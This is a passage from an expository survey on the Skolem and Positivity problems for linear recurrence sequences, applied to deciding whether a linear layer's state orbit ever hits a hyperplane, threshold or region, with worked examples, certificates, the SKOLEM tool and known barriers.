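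Bacik and colleagues report that an algorithm decides the Skolem Problem for all integer sequences up to order 7 that stay integer-valued when the recurrence runs backwards. Algorithms that rely on unproved conjectures cover more cases, and some have software implementations.

### How hard the problem is to compute

The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Bacik and colleagues describe a proof by Blondel and Portier that uses a machine with finitely many states joined by arrows. The matrix A has a 1 for each arrow and 0 elsewhere. With suitable vectors c and h, c·Aⁿh counts the n-step paths from a starting state to an accepting state, so it is zero exactly when no such path exists.

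A small example has two separate loops. The first has two states and accepts at even steps. The second has three states and accepts at steps that leave remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 3. The counts at steps 0 to 5 are 2, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 0, so the first zero comes at step 5. With many loops of different lengths, finding a zero means finding a step that satisfies many remainder conditions at once. The counts repeat after a known period, so checking one full period decides such an instance, but the period can be exponentially long.

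This hardness is separate from the open question of decidability. It also depends on sequences of growing order, because every loop adds entries to the state. For sequences of order at most 4, *On the complexity of the Skolem Problem at low orders* places the problem in the class coRP. If such a sequence has a zero, the randomised algorithm always reports that it does, so a report that the orbit never hits the hyperplane is always correct. If the sequence has no zero, the algorithm wrongly reports one with probability at most one half, and repeating the run makes this error as unlikely as desired.

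The algorithm first computes an upper limit N on the steps where a zero could occur, then finds the p-adic zeros digit by digit, as in the calculation for 6ⁿ − 16. At each digit, it discards every remainder that contains no p-adic zero. If p is larger than d + 1, each of the L subsequences has at most d − 1 p-adic zeros, so few candidates remain. For 6ⁿ − 16 and N = 624, the only candidate is step 588. The last stage is the only one that needs randomness. It uses a randomised test, as for small subspaces, to check whether the term at each candidate step is zero.

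The search up to a chosen N works at any order, but the number of subsequences can grow exponentially with the order. The power L can be as large as pᵈ − 1, which is 2,400 for order 4 and p = 7, and about 10²⁷¹ for order 128 and p = 131.

### An unsolved sequence of order 6

In their July 2026 survey, Bacik and colleagues give a specific sequence of whole numbers for which they cannot solve the Skolem Problem:

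u(n) = 2(−4 + 7i)ⁿ + 2(−4 − 7i)ⁿ + 4(8 + i)ⁿ + 4(8 − i)ⁿ + n.

This is V(n) + n. It starts 12, 49, 374, 6003, 21520, 150773, and multiplying out its characteristic polynomial gives the rule

u(n+6) = 10u(n+5) − 19u(n+4) + 532u(n+3) − 5267u(n+2) + 8970u(n+1) − 4225u(n).

The roots are those in the table, with 1 now a double root, which is where the term n comes from.

Dividing the nth term by 16ⁿ turns the sequence into a small stable layer. Its transition matrix has three blocks along the diagonal:

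[[−0.25, −0.4375], [0.4375, −0.25]],

[[0.5, −0.0625], [0.0625, 0.5]],

[[0.0625, 0.0625], [0, 0.0625]].

Suppose the initial state is h = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1) and the target is the hyperplane 4s₁ + 8s₃ + s₅ = 0. The weighted sum at step n is u(n)/16ⁿ. Bfloat16 represents every weight exactly, and no eigenvalue has absolute value above 0.504. Nobody knows whether the exact orbit of this six-dimensional layer ever hits the hyperplane.

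Remainders can't prove that the sequence is never zero because, as Bacik and colleagues show, infinitely many of its terms are divisible by m for every whole number m ≥ 2. But they do narrow down where a zero could be. Since V(n) is a multiple of 4, u(n) can be zero only if n is also a multiple of 4. A similar calculation modulo 16 shows that n must leave remainder 4 when divided by 16.

The p-adic search goes much further and shows that the sequence has no zero from step 0 to step 10¹⁰⁰⁰. For p = 17 the sequence splits into 16 subsequences, and a program took about 45 seconds to find that each has exactly one 17-adic zero. Only one of these subsequences contains steps with the right remainder, so the whole sequence has at most one zero. All 16 of the 17-adic zeros have a non-zero digit at position 818 in base 17, counting from 0 at the right. A whole number up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ has no non-zero digit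 that far left, so none of the 16 is a step in that range.

A computer running the layer at a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁶ steps. For this layer in exact arithmetic, the bounded result covers any run that could take place, and only the claim about all future steps lacks a proof.

Changing the coefficient 4 to 2 gives the case with equal coefficients. Bacik and colleagues computed that no term of that sequence is zero.

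### Status in December 2026

The Skolem Problem is still open, even at order 5. *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (September 2026) lists the general problem as open, as does the November paper on positivity proofs for third-order holonomic sequences.

On 6 October 2026, between those two papers, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of mathematical results written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) indexed 103 groups of these results, covering theoretical computer science, combinatorics, logic and some neighbouring fields. None of these groups concerns the Skolem Problem or the Positivity Problem.

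The conditional algorithm for sequences without repeated roots relies on two conjectures in number theory, the Exponential Local-Global Principle and the p-adic Schanuel Conjecture. Fortnow's index omits most number theory, so a result on either conjecture could exist without being listed there.

Another conditional algorithm covers all sequences but assumes that the gaps between primes are very small, in line with Cramér's heuristic that gaps near a large number x are at most about (log x)². The release includes what Leech and colleagues describe as a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Such a result limits the error in the usual estimate for the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), which still allows gaps of about that size. Even the full Riemann hypothesis would only lower the limit to about √x · log x, so neither result justifies the algorithm's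 assumption.

A problem's absence from the release is weak evidence about its difficulty. According to *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026), the model tried about 4,000 problems and used an average of roughly three hours of computing for each one it solved. Aaronson reported further AI results later in October, including a faster algorithm for the logic problem 3SAT, but they concern other questions.

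Another result in the release shows that an open decision problem can turn out to be undecidable. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, reports that OpenAI proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The same was already known for whole numbers.

Nobody has proved the problem undecidable for hyperplanes, so a general algorithm may exist. For now, if a layer and a hyperplane fall outside the solved classes, no tool is guaranteed to return an answer. If the search ends without finding a hit or proving safety, the result to report is the largest step number it ruled out.

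## Searching for a hit and for a proof of no hit at the same time

When no theorem covers a layer and hyperplane, a checker can run two searches in parallel. One computes u(0), u(1), u(2), ... and stops at the first zero. The other looks for a certificate that no term is zero. If either search stops, its answer is correct, but both might run forever on some instances. Conjectures in number theory imply that one of the two always stops for large classes of sequences.

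### Certificates from remainders

The simplest certificate that a sequence of whole numbers has no zero is a whole number m ≥ 2 that divides none of its terms, since every such m divides zero.

The earlier proof that the rotating example never reaches the line where its first coordinate is zero used the certificate m = 5. A program can find such a certificate from the recurrence alone. The whole numbers in that proof, the real parts r(n) of (3 + 4i)ⁿ, start 1, 3, −7, −117 and obey

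r(n+2) = 6r(n+1) − 25r(n).

Modulo 5, the rule becomes r(n+2) ≡ r(n+1), so the remainders are 1, 3, 3, 3 and so on, never 0. A search that tries m = 2, 3, 4 and so on in order would stop at m = 2, because modulo 2 the rule becomes r(n+2) ≡ r(n) and the first two terms are odd, so every term is odd.

Checking a candidate m always finishes. Each remainder depends only on the d before it, and there are only mᵈ possible blocks of d remainders. Some block must therefore recur, and from then on the remainders repeat. If 0 appears only before the repeating part, the checker can compute the exact terms at those steps to see whether any is 0.

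Remainders give no information about signs, so this kind of certificate can't show that an orbit stays out of a half-space.

### A zero before the start

The Fibonacci numbers without their initial zero are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ... All of them are positive, yet every positive integer m divides infinitely many of them. Running the rule backwards from 1, 1 gives 1 − 1 = 0 at step −1. The rule also runs backwards modulo m, so the remainders repeat in both directions and the 0 at step −1 recurs. Modulo 3, for example, they start 1, 1, 2, 0. Bacik and colleagues discuss this sequence in their survey.

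A backward step divides by the last coefficient of the recurrence, which is possible modulo m only if m shares no factor with that coefficient. Primes that divide the last coefficient can therefore still work, and a checker should try them early. Lipton, Luca and colleagues (2022), in *On the Skolem Problem and the Skolem Conjecture*, give an example of order 5:

u(n+5) = 9u(n+4) − 10u(n+3) + 522u(n+2) − 4745u(n+1) + 4225u(n),

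starting −30, −27, 0, 469, 1762. Its roots are −4 ± 7i, 8 ± i and 1, the pattern for which no general algorithm is known. The zero at step 2 rules out every modulus that has no factor in common with 4225 = 5² × 13². But 12,625 = 101 × 5³ divides no term after step 2, which proves that the zero at step 2 is the only one from step 0 on.

Another remedy is to ask whether the sequence has a zero at any step, including negative ones. This is the Bi-Skolem Problem. The shifted Fibonacci sequence then counts as having a zero, so it is correct that no modulus rules one out. The Lucas numbers 2, 1, 3, 4, 7, 11 follow the same rule and continue backwards as −1, 3, −4, 7. Modulo 5 they cycle through 2, 1, 3, 4, which proves that they have no zero in either direction.

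### The Exponential Local-Global Principle

Skolem conjectured in 1937 that two-sided sequences without zeros always have a certificate of this kind, provided that no characteristic root repeats. Sequences without repeated roots are called simple. Running a recurrence backwards can produce fractions, but their denominators contain only the primes of some fixed number b. The conjecture, now usually known as the Exponential Local-Global Principle, is as follows:

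*If a simple two-sided sequence has no zero, then some m ≥ 2 that shares no factor with b divides none of its numerators.*

If the principle is true, the two parallel searches always settle the Bi-Skolem Problem for simple sequences. One search checks steps 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, and the other checks the allowed values of m.

The restriction to simple sequences is necessary. Lipton and colleagues give the example (2n + 1)2ⁿ, which has the double root 2. It is never zero because 2n + 1 is odd, but every odd m divides 2n + 1 for infinitely many n, so no odd modulus can rule out a zero. Most layers satisfy the restriction. A diagonal matrix, or one made of shrinking rotations, always gives a simple sequence, even if some of its eigenvalues coincide. A constant input adds the root 1 and keeps the sequence simple unless 1 is already an eigenvalue. The unsolved order-6 sequence is not simple,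 so the principle gives no reason to expect a modular certificate for it.

The principle is open in general, but mathematicians have proved it for all simple sequences of order 2 and for some families of order 3. Csanád Bertók and Lajos Hajdu also proved that it holds for almost all instances, in a precise statistical sense.

### From one zero to all of them

A two-sided search that finds a zero at step −1 answers the Bi-Skolem Problem, but that zero is not a hit, because a layer starts at step 0. The checker still has to show that no other zero exists. *Skolem Meets Schanuel* (Bilu, Luca and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for this, which they call leapfrogging in later work.

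The algorithm renumbers the steps so that the known zero is at step 0. It then finds a jump M such that none of the terms at M, −M, 2M, −2M and so on is zero. The remaining steps form M − 1 two-sided sequences, and the algorithm searches each for a zero or a modulus. Whenever it finds a new zero, it computes a new jump and splits that sequence again. A non-degenerate sequence has only finitely many zeros, so the splitting must end.

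For the Fibonacci numbers, the jump can be M = 1. The highest power of 5 that divides the nth Fibonacci number is also the highest that divides n. For example, it is 5 for both 10 and the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and 25 for both 25 and the twenty-fifth, 75,025. Every power of 5 divides zero, but only finitely many divide a nonzero n, so the nth Fibonacci number can be zero only at n = 0. The shifted sequence therefore has no zero from step 0 on.

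For the order-5 sequence above, the algorithm finds the zero at step 2 and a jump of 14. The other 13 subsequences have no zeros, because their terms are odd at odd steps and not divisible by 29 at even steps. This certificate is much easier to check than the one with modulus 12,625.

### The p-adic Schanuel Conjecture

To find the jump, the algorithm uses the p-adic power series from Skolem's proof,

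u(Ln) = a₀ + a₁n + a₂n² + …,

where a₀ = 0 because step 0 is a zero. If a high enough power of p divides n, the first term with a non-zero coefficient is p-adically larger than all the later terms, so the sum can't be zero. The algorithm therefore needs to know which coefficient is the first non-zero one.

Each coefficient is a polynomial expression in p-adic logarithms of the characteristic roots. A program can compute its digits, and a non-zero digit proves that the coefficient is non-zero. A long run of zero digits proves nothing. The weak p-adic Schanuel Conjecture fills this gap:

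*If the p-adic logarithms of some algebraic numbers satisfy no linear equation with rational coefficients and zero constant term, apart from the trivial one, then they satisfy no non-trivial polynomial equation with algebraic coefficients.*

If the conjecture is true, a coefficient is zero only if its formula cancels symbolically, which the program can check by algebra. Armand Brumer proved the conjecture for linear equations in 1967.

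The full conjecture also covers exponentials. Take s p-adic numbers t₁, …, t_s that are linearly independent over the rationals and small enough for the exponential series to converge. Under the conjecture, at least s of the 2s numbers t₁, …, t_s, exp(t₁), …, exp(t_s) are algebraically independent, meaning no non-trivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients relates them.

| Task | What guarantees that the search stops |
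|---|---|
| Decide whether a simple two-sided sequence has a zero | Local-Global Principle |
| Find all zeros of a simple sequence of order at most 7 | Local-Global Principle |
| Find all zeros of a simple sequence of any order | Local-Global Principle and weak p-adic Schanuel Conjecture |
| Find all p-adic zeros of a sequence for a suitable prime | Full p-adic Schanuel Conjecture |

The program's answers don't depend on either conjecture, because each certificate it returns is a complete proof that can be checked without assuming them. But if the Local-Global Principle is false, the program may try moduli forever on some sequence, and if the Schanuel Conjecture is false, it may compute digits forever without finding a non-zero one.

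### The SKOLEM tool

Bilu and colleagues implemented leapfrogging in a program called SKOLEM, which anyone can use online. The user enters the coefficients and first terms of a recurrence, all whole numbers. For a simple, non-degenerate sequence, the tool looks for all zeros at positive and negative steps and prints a certificate that there are no others.

SKOLEM solved several examples that had been beyond known methods. One is a sequence of order 6 with roots 1 ± 2i, (3 ± √−11)/2 and (1 ± √−19)/2. Lipton and colleagues had proved that every positive integer divides infinitely many terms of this sequence, and SKOLEM proved that the only zero is at step 0. For another sequence, of order 8, it proved that the only zeros are at steps 0, 1 and 4.

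Bilu and colleagues also ran SKOLEM for up to 60 seconds each on 82,360 random recurrences of orders 2 to 10, with coefficients between −20 and 20. In a second experiment, with 11,789 sequences, they set the limit at 60 seconds times the order.

| Order | Timeouts with 60 seconds | Timeouts with 60 seconds × order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 1 in 27,440 | None |
| 5 | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 46.3% | 27.8% |
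| 7 | 85.3% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 95.8% | 93.9% |
| 9 | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.4% |

A sequence that times out may still be covered by the known theorems, because most random recurrences have at most two dominant roots. But Bilu and colleagues expect the older algorithms behind such results to be impractical, because the constants in their bounds are huge. SKOLEM's certificates often take much less computation to find when the order is small.

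Three rotation blocks give a sequence of order 6, so most whole layers are far too large for SKOLEM. Stored weights can also produce coefficients much larger than those in the test sequences, which were at most 20. If every entry of a 6×6 matrix is a multiple of 1/256, converting the recurrence to whole-number coefficients can multiply the last coefficient by 256⁶, about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. SKOLEM is therefore most useful when the score depends on only two or three blocks with simple entries.

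### Zeros that are not steps

SKOLEM now also has a p-adic mode (Bacik, Ouaknine and colleagues, 2026, *On the p-adic Skolem Problem*). It isolates every p-adic zero of a sequence and computes the digits of each. This method produced the bound of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for the unsolved order-6 sequence. As with leapfrogging, its output is correct without relying on any conjecture.

The p-adic mode can't decide every instance, because some p-adic zeros are fractions and the digits alone don't always show whether a zero is a whole number. Bacik, Ouaknine and colleagues give the example 4ⁿ + 2. At steps 2, 5 and 14, its terms are divisible by 9, 27 and 81, and the pattern continues through all powers of 3. These steps have the form (1 + 3ᵏ)/2, so they approach ½ in the 3-adic sense. ½ is a zero because 4 has two square roots, and if 4^½ means −2, then 4^½ + 2 = 0. Here the fraction is easy to recognise, and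 no term is 0 modulo 5, so there is no whole-number zero.

A twisted rational zero is a rational number at which the closed form equals zero once its terms are multiplied by suitable roots of unity. For example, 0 is a twisted rational zero of 4ⁿ + 1, because changing the sign of one term gives 4⁰ − 1 = 0. For all but finitely many primes p, every rational p-adic zero is a twisted rational zero. A non-degenerate sequence has only finitely many twisted rational zeros.

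In September 2026, Bacik (2026), in *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences*, used them to show that a search for modular certificates can't restrict itself to powers of single primes. One of the paper's examples is

u(n) = −(4ⁿ + 1)(4ⁿ − 2)(4ⁿ + 2).

The sequence has no zero at any step, but 0 and ½ are twisted zeros. For every odd prime p, at least one of them is a p-adic zero, so every power of p divides some term. The two-sided problem allows only odd moduli, because terms at negative steps have powers of 2 in their denominators.

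Combining the primes 5 and 17 proves that no term is zero. The prime 5 divides u(n) only when n is odd, and 17 divides it only when n has remainder 2 modulo 4. No n meets both conditions, so 85 divides no term. A checker that tried only prime powers, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, would never find a proof. Bacik conjectures that twisted zeros are the only reason prime powers can fail.

The same paper proves a local-global principle for two sequences at once, assuming the full p-adic Schanuel Conjecture. The sequences must have no common factor when written as polynomials in n and independent exponentials. Also, no product of powers of the characteristic roots may equal a root of unity other than 1. Under these conditions, if the two sequences are never zero at the same step, then there are primes p and q and an exponent k such that they are never both zero modulo (pq)ᵏ at the same step. One prime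 excludes the twisted zeros at whole numbers, and the other excludes the fractional ones.

This covers an unsafe event defined by two exact equalities, such as two output channels being zero at the same step. The unconditional theorem on small subspaces needs 120 independent equalities for an orbit of dimension 128. With two suitable equalities, a search for either a common zero or a modulus that rules one out will stop if the Schanuel Conjecture is true, even if the Local-Global Principle is false. If the search stops at a common zero before step 0, the checker has to continue with another method. An algorithm by Bacik, Ouaknine and colleagues decides the question from step 0 on, under the same conjecture.

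### Deciding the question for almost all steps

Another approach restricts which steps are checked instead of which sequences are allowed. A Universal Skolem Set is an infinite set of step numbers for which a single algorithm can decide, for any linear recurrence sequence, whether it has a zero at a step in the set. If the set of all steps were a Universal Skolem Set, the Skolem Problem would be decidable.

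The first such set, from 2021, has density zero, which means that its share of the whole numbers up to X approaches zero as X grows. A later set contains more than 29 per cent of whole numbers. *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* gives a set of density one, whose share approaches 100 per cent, and the proof uses no unproved assumption.

The construction depends on a measure H of the size of a sequence of whole numbers. H is the largest of the order and the absolute values of the coefficients and initial terms. A zero at step n is called large if

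n ≥ exp(exp(10H log H)), which equals e raised to the power H^(10H).

The density-one set consists of all steps that are not a large zero of any non-degenerate sequence. We can decide whether a particular sequence has a zero in the set by checking the steps up to that sequence's bound, because any later zero would be large and therefore outside the set.

The new density-one result is of limited use to a verifier. A non-degenerate sequence has only finitely many zeros, so almost all steps are already safe. The result adds that a hit beyond the bound could occur only within a sparse set of steps, which is the same for all sequences, but a single hit there would still make the layer unsafe. If finitely many of these density-one sets together contained every step, they would give an algorithm for the full problem.

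### The argument from gaps between primes

The same 2026 paper argues that large zeros probably don't exist. Suppose that u(n) = 0 at a very large step n, and write n = P + m, where P is a prime slightly below n. By Fermat's little theorem, 2^P and 2 leave the same remainder when divided by P, so 2ⁿ and 2 × 2ᵐ do too. Characteristic roots behave similarly, except that the Pth power may turn one root into another. The equation u(n) = 0 therefore becomes a modified equation modulo P at the much smaller step m.

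For all but a sparse set of "bad" primes P, the modified equation holds modulo P only if it holds exactly. Each remaining "good" prime just below n therefore gives a different zero m of one of a limited number of modified sequences. Known bounds on the number of zeros then limit the number of good primes in that range.

The paper assumes that Cramér's conjectured limit on the gaps between primes also holds, up to a constant factor, for the gaps between good primes. Under this assumption, no sequence with H above some constant has a large zero. Checking every step up to the bound would then decide the Skolem Problem for such a sequence, even if it has repeated roots. Only finitely many sequences have a smaller H, so a finite list of answers would cover them, but nobody has that list.

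Bacik points out that the assumption here affects correctness as well as termination. If it is false, a checker that reaches the bound without finding a zero could wrongly declare the layer safe. The bound is also far too large to reach. For Berstel's sequence, H = 4 and the bound is about e^(1.2 × 10²⁴), while the last zero is at step 52. For the unsolved order-6 sequence, H = 150,773 and the exponent alone has about 7.8 million digits.

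Actual zeros seem to come much earlier. The paper reports no known family of non-degenerate sequences with zeros at steps even exponentially large in H. In the main SKOLEM experiment, the tool finished 42,346 sequences and found no zeros after step 9. This makes a late first hit unlikely for a typical small sequence, but it doesn't rule one out for a particular layer.

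## Thresholds and bounded regions as targets

Most safety monitors check whether a score exceeds a limit or a state lies in a certain region, not whether an exact equality holds. These conditions depend on signs, so remainders and p-adic sizes don't provide certificates for them. The remaining methods compare the ordinary absolute values of the terms.

### A score with a limit

Suppose an alarm sounds when the score c·s exceeds a limit θ. With a constant input or none, the margin u(n) = θ − c·s(n) is a linear recurrence sequence. The alarm never sounds if and only if no term of u is negative, and deciding whether this holds is the Positivity Problem.

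An example from Bacik and colleagues translates into a layer with three entries. The first two rotate by 36.87 degrees per step without shrinking, and the third is multiplied by 0.6. The score is

24 × 0.6ⁿ − 50 cos(n × 36.87°),

which at steps 0 to 6 is about −26, −25.6, −5.4, 22.8, 45.3, 51.7 and 38.7. In the long run the first term vanishes and the second keeps swinging between −50 and 50.

The alarm never sounds with a limit of 52. The decaying term is below 2 from step 5 on, so the score stays below 52, and the scores at steps 0 to 4 are lower still. The alarm sounds infinitely often with a limit of 49, because the angle is not a rational fraction of a full turn, so the cosine comes arbitrarily close to −1.

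A limit of exactly 50 is harder. The alarm sounds at step 5, but whether it sounds again depends on which shrinks faster, the gap between the swinging term and 50 or the decaying term. If the decaying term starts at 1 instead of 24, the score at step 5 is only 49.93, and whether the alarm ever sounds depends on the same comparison. Baker's theorem settles this, as it did for small subspaces, by giving a computable step after which the decaying term is too small to close the gap and the alarm can't sound.

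### Why this is at least as hard as the Skolem Problem

A whole number is non-zero exactly when its square is at least 1. For a sequence u of whole numbers, therefore, no term is zero exactly when

u(n)² − 1 ≥ 0 for every n.

The left-hand side is also a linear recurrence sequence. The roots of u(n)² are products of two roots of u, so u(n)² has order at most d(d+1)/2, and subtracting 1 adds at most one root. An algorithm for the Positivity Problem would therefore also solve the Skolem Problem.

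In the earlier rotating example, the whole numbers were the real parts of (3 + 4i)ⁿ, which start 1, 3, −7, −117. Squaring each and subtracting 1 gives 0, 8, 48, 13,688. This sequence has order 4, with roots 25, −7 ± 24i and 1. Its terms are all non-negative because the orbit never reaches the line.

### What an algorithm can decide

*Positivity Problems for Low-Order Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Ouaknine and Worrell, 2013) proves that the Positivity Problem is decidable up to order 5. A 2012 article had announced a proof for order 4, but that proof was later acknowledged to have a major error in the hardest case.

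The proof starts from an older result that a non-zero sequence has infinitely many negative terms if none of its dominant roots is a positive real number. This settles the case that blocks a solution to the Skolem Problem at order 5, where the roots are two complex pairs of equal modulus and a real root of smaller modulus. Such an orbit is certain to cross the boundary, whether or not it ever lands exactly on it.

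Otherwise there is a positive dominant root ρ. If it comes with one complex pair and none of the three repeats, dividing by ρⁿ gives

u(n)/ρⁿ = a + b cos(nα + φ) + r(n),

where b is positive and r(n) decays exponentially. As in the example, the sign of a − b settles the long run unless a = b, when Baker's theorem is needed. The number of smaller roots doesn't matter, so the same argument works for larger layers with these three dominant roots.

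With five dominant roots, two rotating angles define a point on a torus, the surface of a ring. If no whole-number relation links the angles and a full turn, the orbit comes arbitrarily close to every point of the torus. Otherwise, the orbit is confined to a smaller part of the torus that a program can compute. Let h be the sum of the two rotating terms. A sequence of order 5 has no other roots, so its terms are all non-negative exactly when a + h is non-negative on the whole torus or, if a relation exists, on all of the smaller part. An algorithm can decide this condition because it is a statement about polynomials over the real numbers.

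The torus argument works for any number of rotations if nothing decays and no root repeats. It therefore covers a LinOSS-IMEX layer of any size under a constant input, as long as rounding has not moved any eigenvalue off the unit circle.

*On the Positivity Problem for Simple Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2013) extends decidability to order 9 for sequences without repeated roots. A layer with four rotation blocks and a constant input gives a sequence of order 9, so every threshold question about it is decidable if the roots are distinct. As with hyperplanes, there can be far too many steps to check by running the layer directly.

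### The barrier at order 6

At order 6, a positive real root and a complex pair can have the same absolute value and each occur twice. Ouaknine and Worrell showed that an algorithm for sequences with such roots would also compute how well certain angles can be approximated by fractions of a full turn.

Take the rotation by 53.13 degrees, without its shrinking factor, and record how far the state is from its starting direction after n steps. After 61 steps it has made nine full turns and is 0.936 degrees off. After 393 steps it has made 58 turns and is 0.130 degrees off, so 58/393 is a good approximation to 53.13/360. Multiplying the step number by the miss allows for the fact that longer runs have more chances to come close:

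| Step | Miss in degrees | Step × miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.13 | 53.1 |
| 61 | 0.936 | 57.1 |
| 393 | 0.130 | 51.2 |

The angle's approximation type is the greatest lower bound of the product over all steps, divided by 360. As we ignore more and more of the early steps, this bound approaches a limit, and that limit divided by 360 is the angle's Lagrange constant. Number theorists can't compute either constant for any rotation whose sine and cosine are non-zero fractions.

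To connect these constants to the Positivity Problem, Ouaknine and Worrell use two sequences of order 6, where α is the rotation angle and r is a positive fraction:

u(n) = r sin(nα) − n(1 − cos(nα)),

v(n) = −r sin(nα) − n(1 − cos(nα)).

Let δ be the miss at step n in radians. When δ is small, the larger of u(n) and v(n) is about rδ − nδ²/2, which is positive when nδ is below 2r. For the 53.13-degree rotation, nδ is 0.893 at step 393, so one of the two sequences is positive at that step if r = 0.5 (2r = 1), and neither is if r = 0.4 (2r = 0.8).

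A Positivity algorithm could determine whether −u and −v stay non-negative from a chosen step on, which would show whether nδ ever falls below about 2r after that step. Repeating this with different values of r would give the approximation type to any accuracy.

Any method that solved this problem would also solve one that number theorists have worked on since the nineteenth century. That is stronger evidence of difficulty than the absence of a proof, since a problem can stay open because few people have tried the right method. Andrey Markov proved in 1879 that the Lagrange constant of a transcendental number lies between 0 and 1/3, but nobody knows where in that range the constant for π is. Aleksandr Khinchin proved in 1926 that both constants are zero for almost every real number. A program that always prints 0 might therefore compute them correctly for all these angles, but no one can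 prove it.

The barrier doesn't show that the problem is undecidable. Ouaknine and Worrell note that a proof of undecidability at order 6 would also have substantial consequences for approximating such numbers. The barrier depends on repeated roots, so it doesn't apply to most layers made of shrinking rotations.

### Knowing that the alarm will stop, but not when

The Ultimate Positivity Problem is to decide whether a sequence is non-negative from some step on. In the first example with a limit of 50, the answer is yes, even though the alarm sounds at step 5. *Ultimate Positivity is Decidable for Simple Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2013) gives an algorithm for sequences of any order without repeated roots.

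The algorithm computes the minimum over the torus of the dominant terms divided by ρⁿ. If the minimum is positive, the margin is eventually positive. If it is negative, the alarm sounds infinitely often. If it is zero, the decaying terms still cannot push the margin below zero infinitely often. This follows from a theorem of Evertse and of van der Poorten and Schlickewei, which shows that unless the dominant part is zero throughout, its absolute value eventually exceeds every exponential with a base smaller than ρ.

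All known proofs of the growth theorem use the Subspace Theorem, which shows that a suitable step exists but gives no bound on it. A checker who learns that the limit is eventually respected therefore still doesn't know how many steps to run before relying on it.

Bacik and colleagues give a concrete case of order 10,

u(n) = w(n)² − 2ⁿ,

where w(n) = 6, 24, 186, 3000, … is half the exponential part V(n) of the unsolved order-6 Skolem sequence. The growth theorem guarantees that u(n) is eventually positive. Direct computation shows that no term up to step one million is negative, and the SKOLEM tool proved that no term is zero, but nobody has ruled out a negative term later on.

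Dividing the nth term by 128ⁿ turns this into a stable ten-dimensional layer with four rotation blocks and two real entries. Nine of its eigenvalues have absolute value 65/128, and the tenth is 1/64. No one knows whether the exact orbit ever enters one particular half-space. A late entry would be an extraordinary coincidence, though, because after step one million it would require two rotating terms to cancel to more than 750,000 decimal places.

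An algorithm that computes when such sequences become permanently positive would also decide the Skolem Problem at order 5. In the open case, u(n) = w(n) + b·rⁿ, where w comes from two pairs of complex roots with equal modulus and r is a smaller real root. Let s be a rational number between r² and the square of that modulus. The sequence w(n)² − sⁿ is eventually positive, so the algorithm would give a step after which w(n)² always exceeds sⁿ. Since s is larger than r², sⁿ also exceeds b²r²ⁿ after a computable step. Beyond both steps, w(n) and b·rⁿ could not cancel, leaving only finitely many values of n to check.

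### Boxes and other polytopes

If the safe states form a box, as with overflow, each face gives a separate Positivity Problem. Separate checks are not enough for a box of unsafe states, because the state has to satisfy several inequalities at the same step. In the shrinking version of the rotating example, the first entry is at least 0.5 at steps 0 and 1, and the second is at least 0.75 only at step 2. The orbit enters both half-spaces but never enters the box where both entries lie between 0.75 and 1, or the larger box where the first entry may be as low as 0.5.

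*The Polyhedron-Hitting Problem* (Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2014) shows how the difficulty depends on the dimensions of the target and the state. A flat polygon has dimension 2 in any state space, while a solid box has the same dimension as the state.

| Dimension of the target | Dimension of the state | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | Decidable in polynomial time |
| 1 or 2 | Any | Decidable |
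| 3 | 3 | Decidable |
| 3 | 4 or more | At least as hard as the Skolem Problem at order 5 |
| 4 or more | At least that of the target | An algorithm would compute approximation types |

A solid box in a 64-dimensional state falls in the last row. The number-theoretic barrier appears earlier than for a single half-space because two inequalities can do the work of one longer sequence. For a rotation angle α and a positive fraction a, consider

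a cos(nα) + n sin(nα) ≥ 0 and a cos(nα) − n sin(nα) ≥ 0.

Both hold exactly when n|sin(nα)| ≤ a cos(nα). For large n, this means that n times the distance from nα to the nearest multiple of 2π is at most about a. The two sequences satisfy the same recurrence of order 4, so a four-dimensional state is enough.

This construction needs a repeated complex pair. Chonev and colleagues report that their method also decides solid targets in four and five dimensions if the matrix is diagonalisable (diagonal in suitable complex coordinates).

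### Curved regions and many starting states

A limit on the length of the state vector defines a ball, which no finite number of flat faces can enclose exactly. A ball is a semialgebraic set, meaning a set defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. *The Semialgebraic Orbit Problem* (Almagor, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2019) gives an algorithm for semialgebraic targets when the state has at most three dimensions. The algorithm also works when the starting state is known only to lie in a given semialgebraic set.

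In higher dimensions, adding coordinates can turn a curved boundary into a flat one. The squared length of the state is a sum of squares of linear recurrence sequences, so it is also a linear recurrence sequence. For a 64-dimensional state, its order is at most 64 × 65/2 = 2,080, and checking whether the length stays within a limit is a Positivity Problem of order at most 2,081.

*Multiple Reachability in Linear Dynamical Systems* uses this idea to reduce every question about reaching one semialgebraic set from another to a question about reaching a polytope from a single starting state. Tarski's algorithm first removes the unknown starting state by turning "some allowed start reaches the target after n steps" into polynomial conditions on the entries of Aⁿ. Each condition then becomes an equation or inequality for one linear recurrence sequence. Curved regions and uncertain starts are therefore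 no harder in principle than a polytope and a single start, although the polytope may lie in a much higher-dimensional space.

According to Karimov and colleagues, reachability remains decidable for states of any dimension if the target is a curve or is contained in a three-dimensional subspace. If the matrix is diagonalisable, an algorithm can also decide whether the orbit enters any given semialgebraic set infinitely often. As with Ultimate Positivity, this does not determine whether the orbit makes a single early visit.

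### Counting visits

Some monitors raise an alarm only after several violations. For one known starting state, this adds no fundamental difficulty. An algorithm for detecting a single violation could find the first one, restart from the next state and repeat until it had counted enough.

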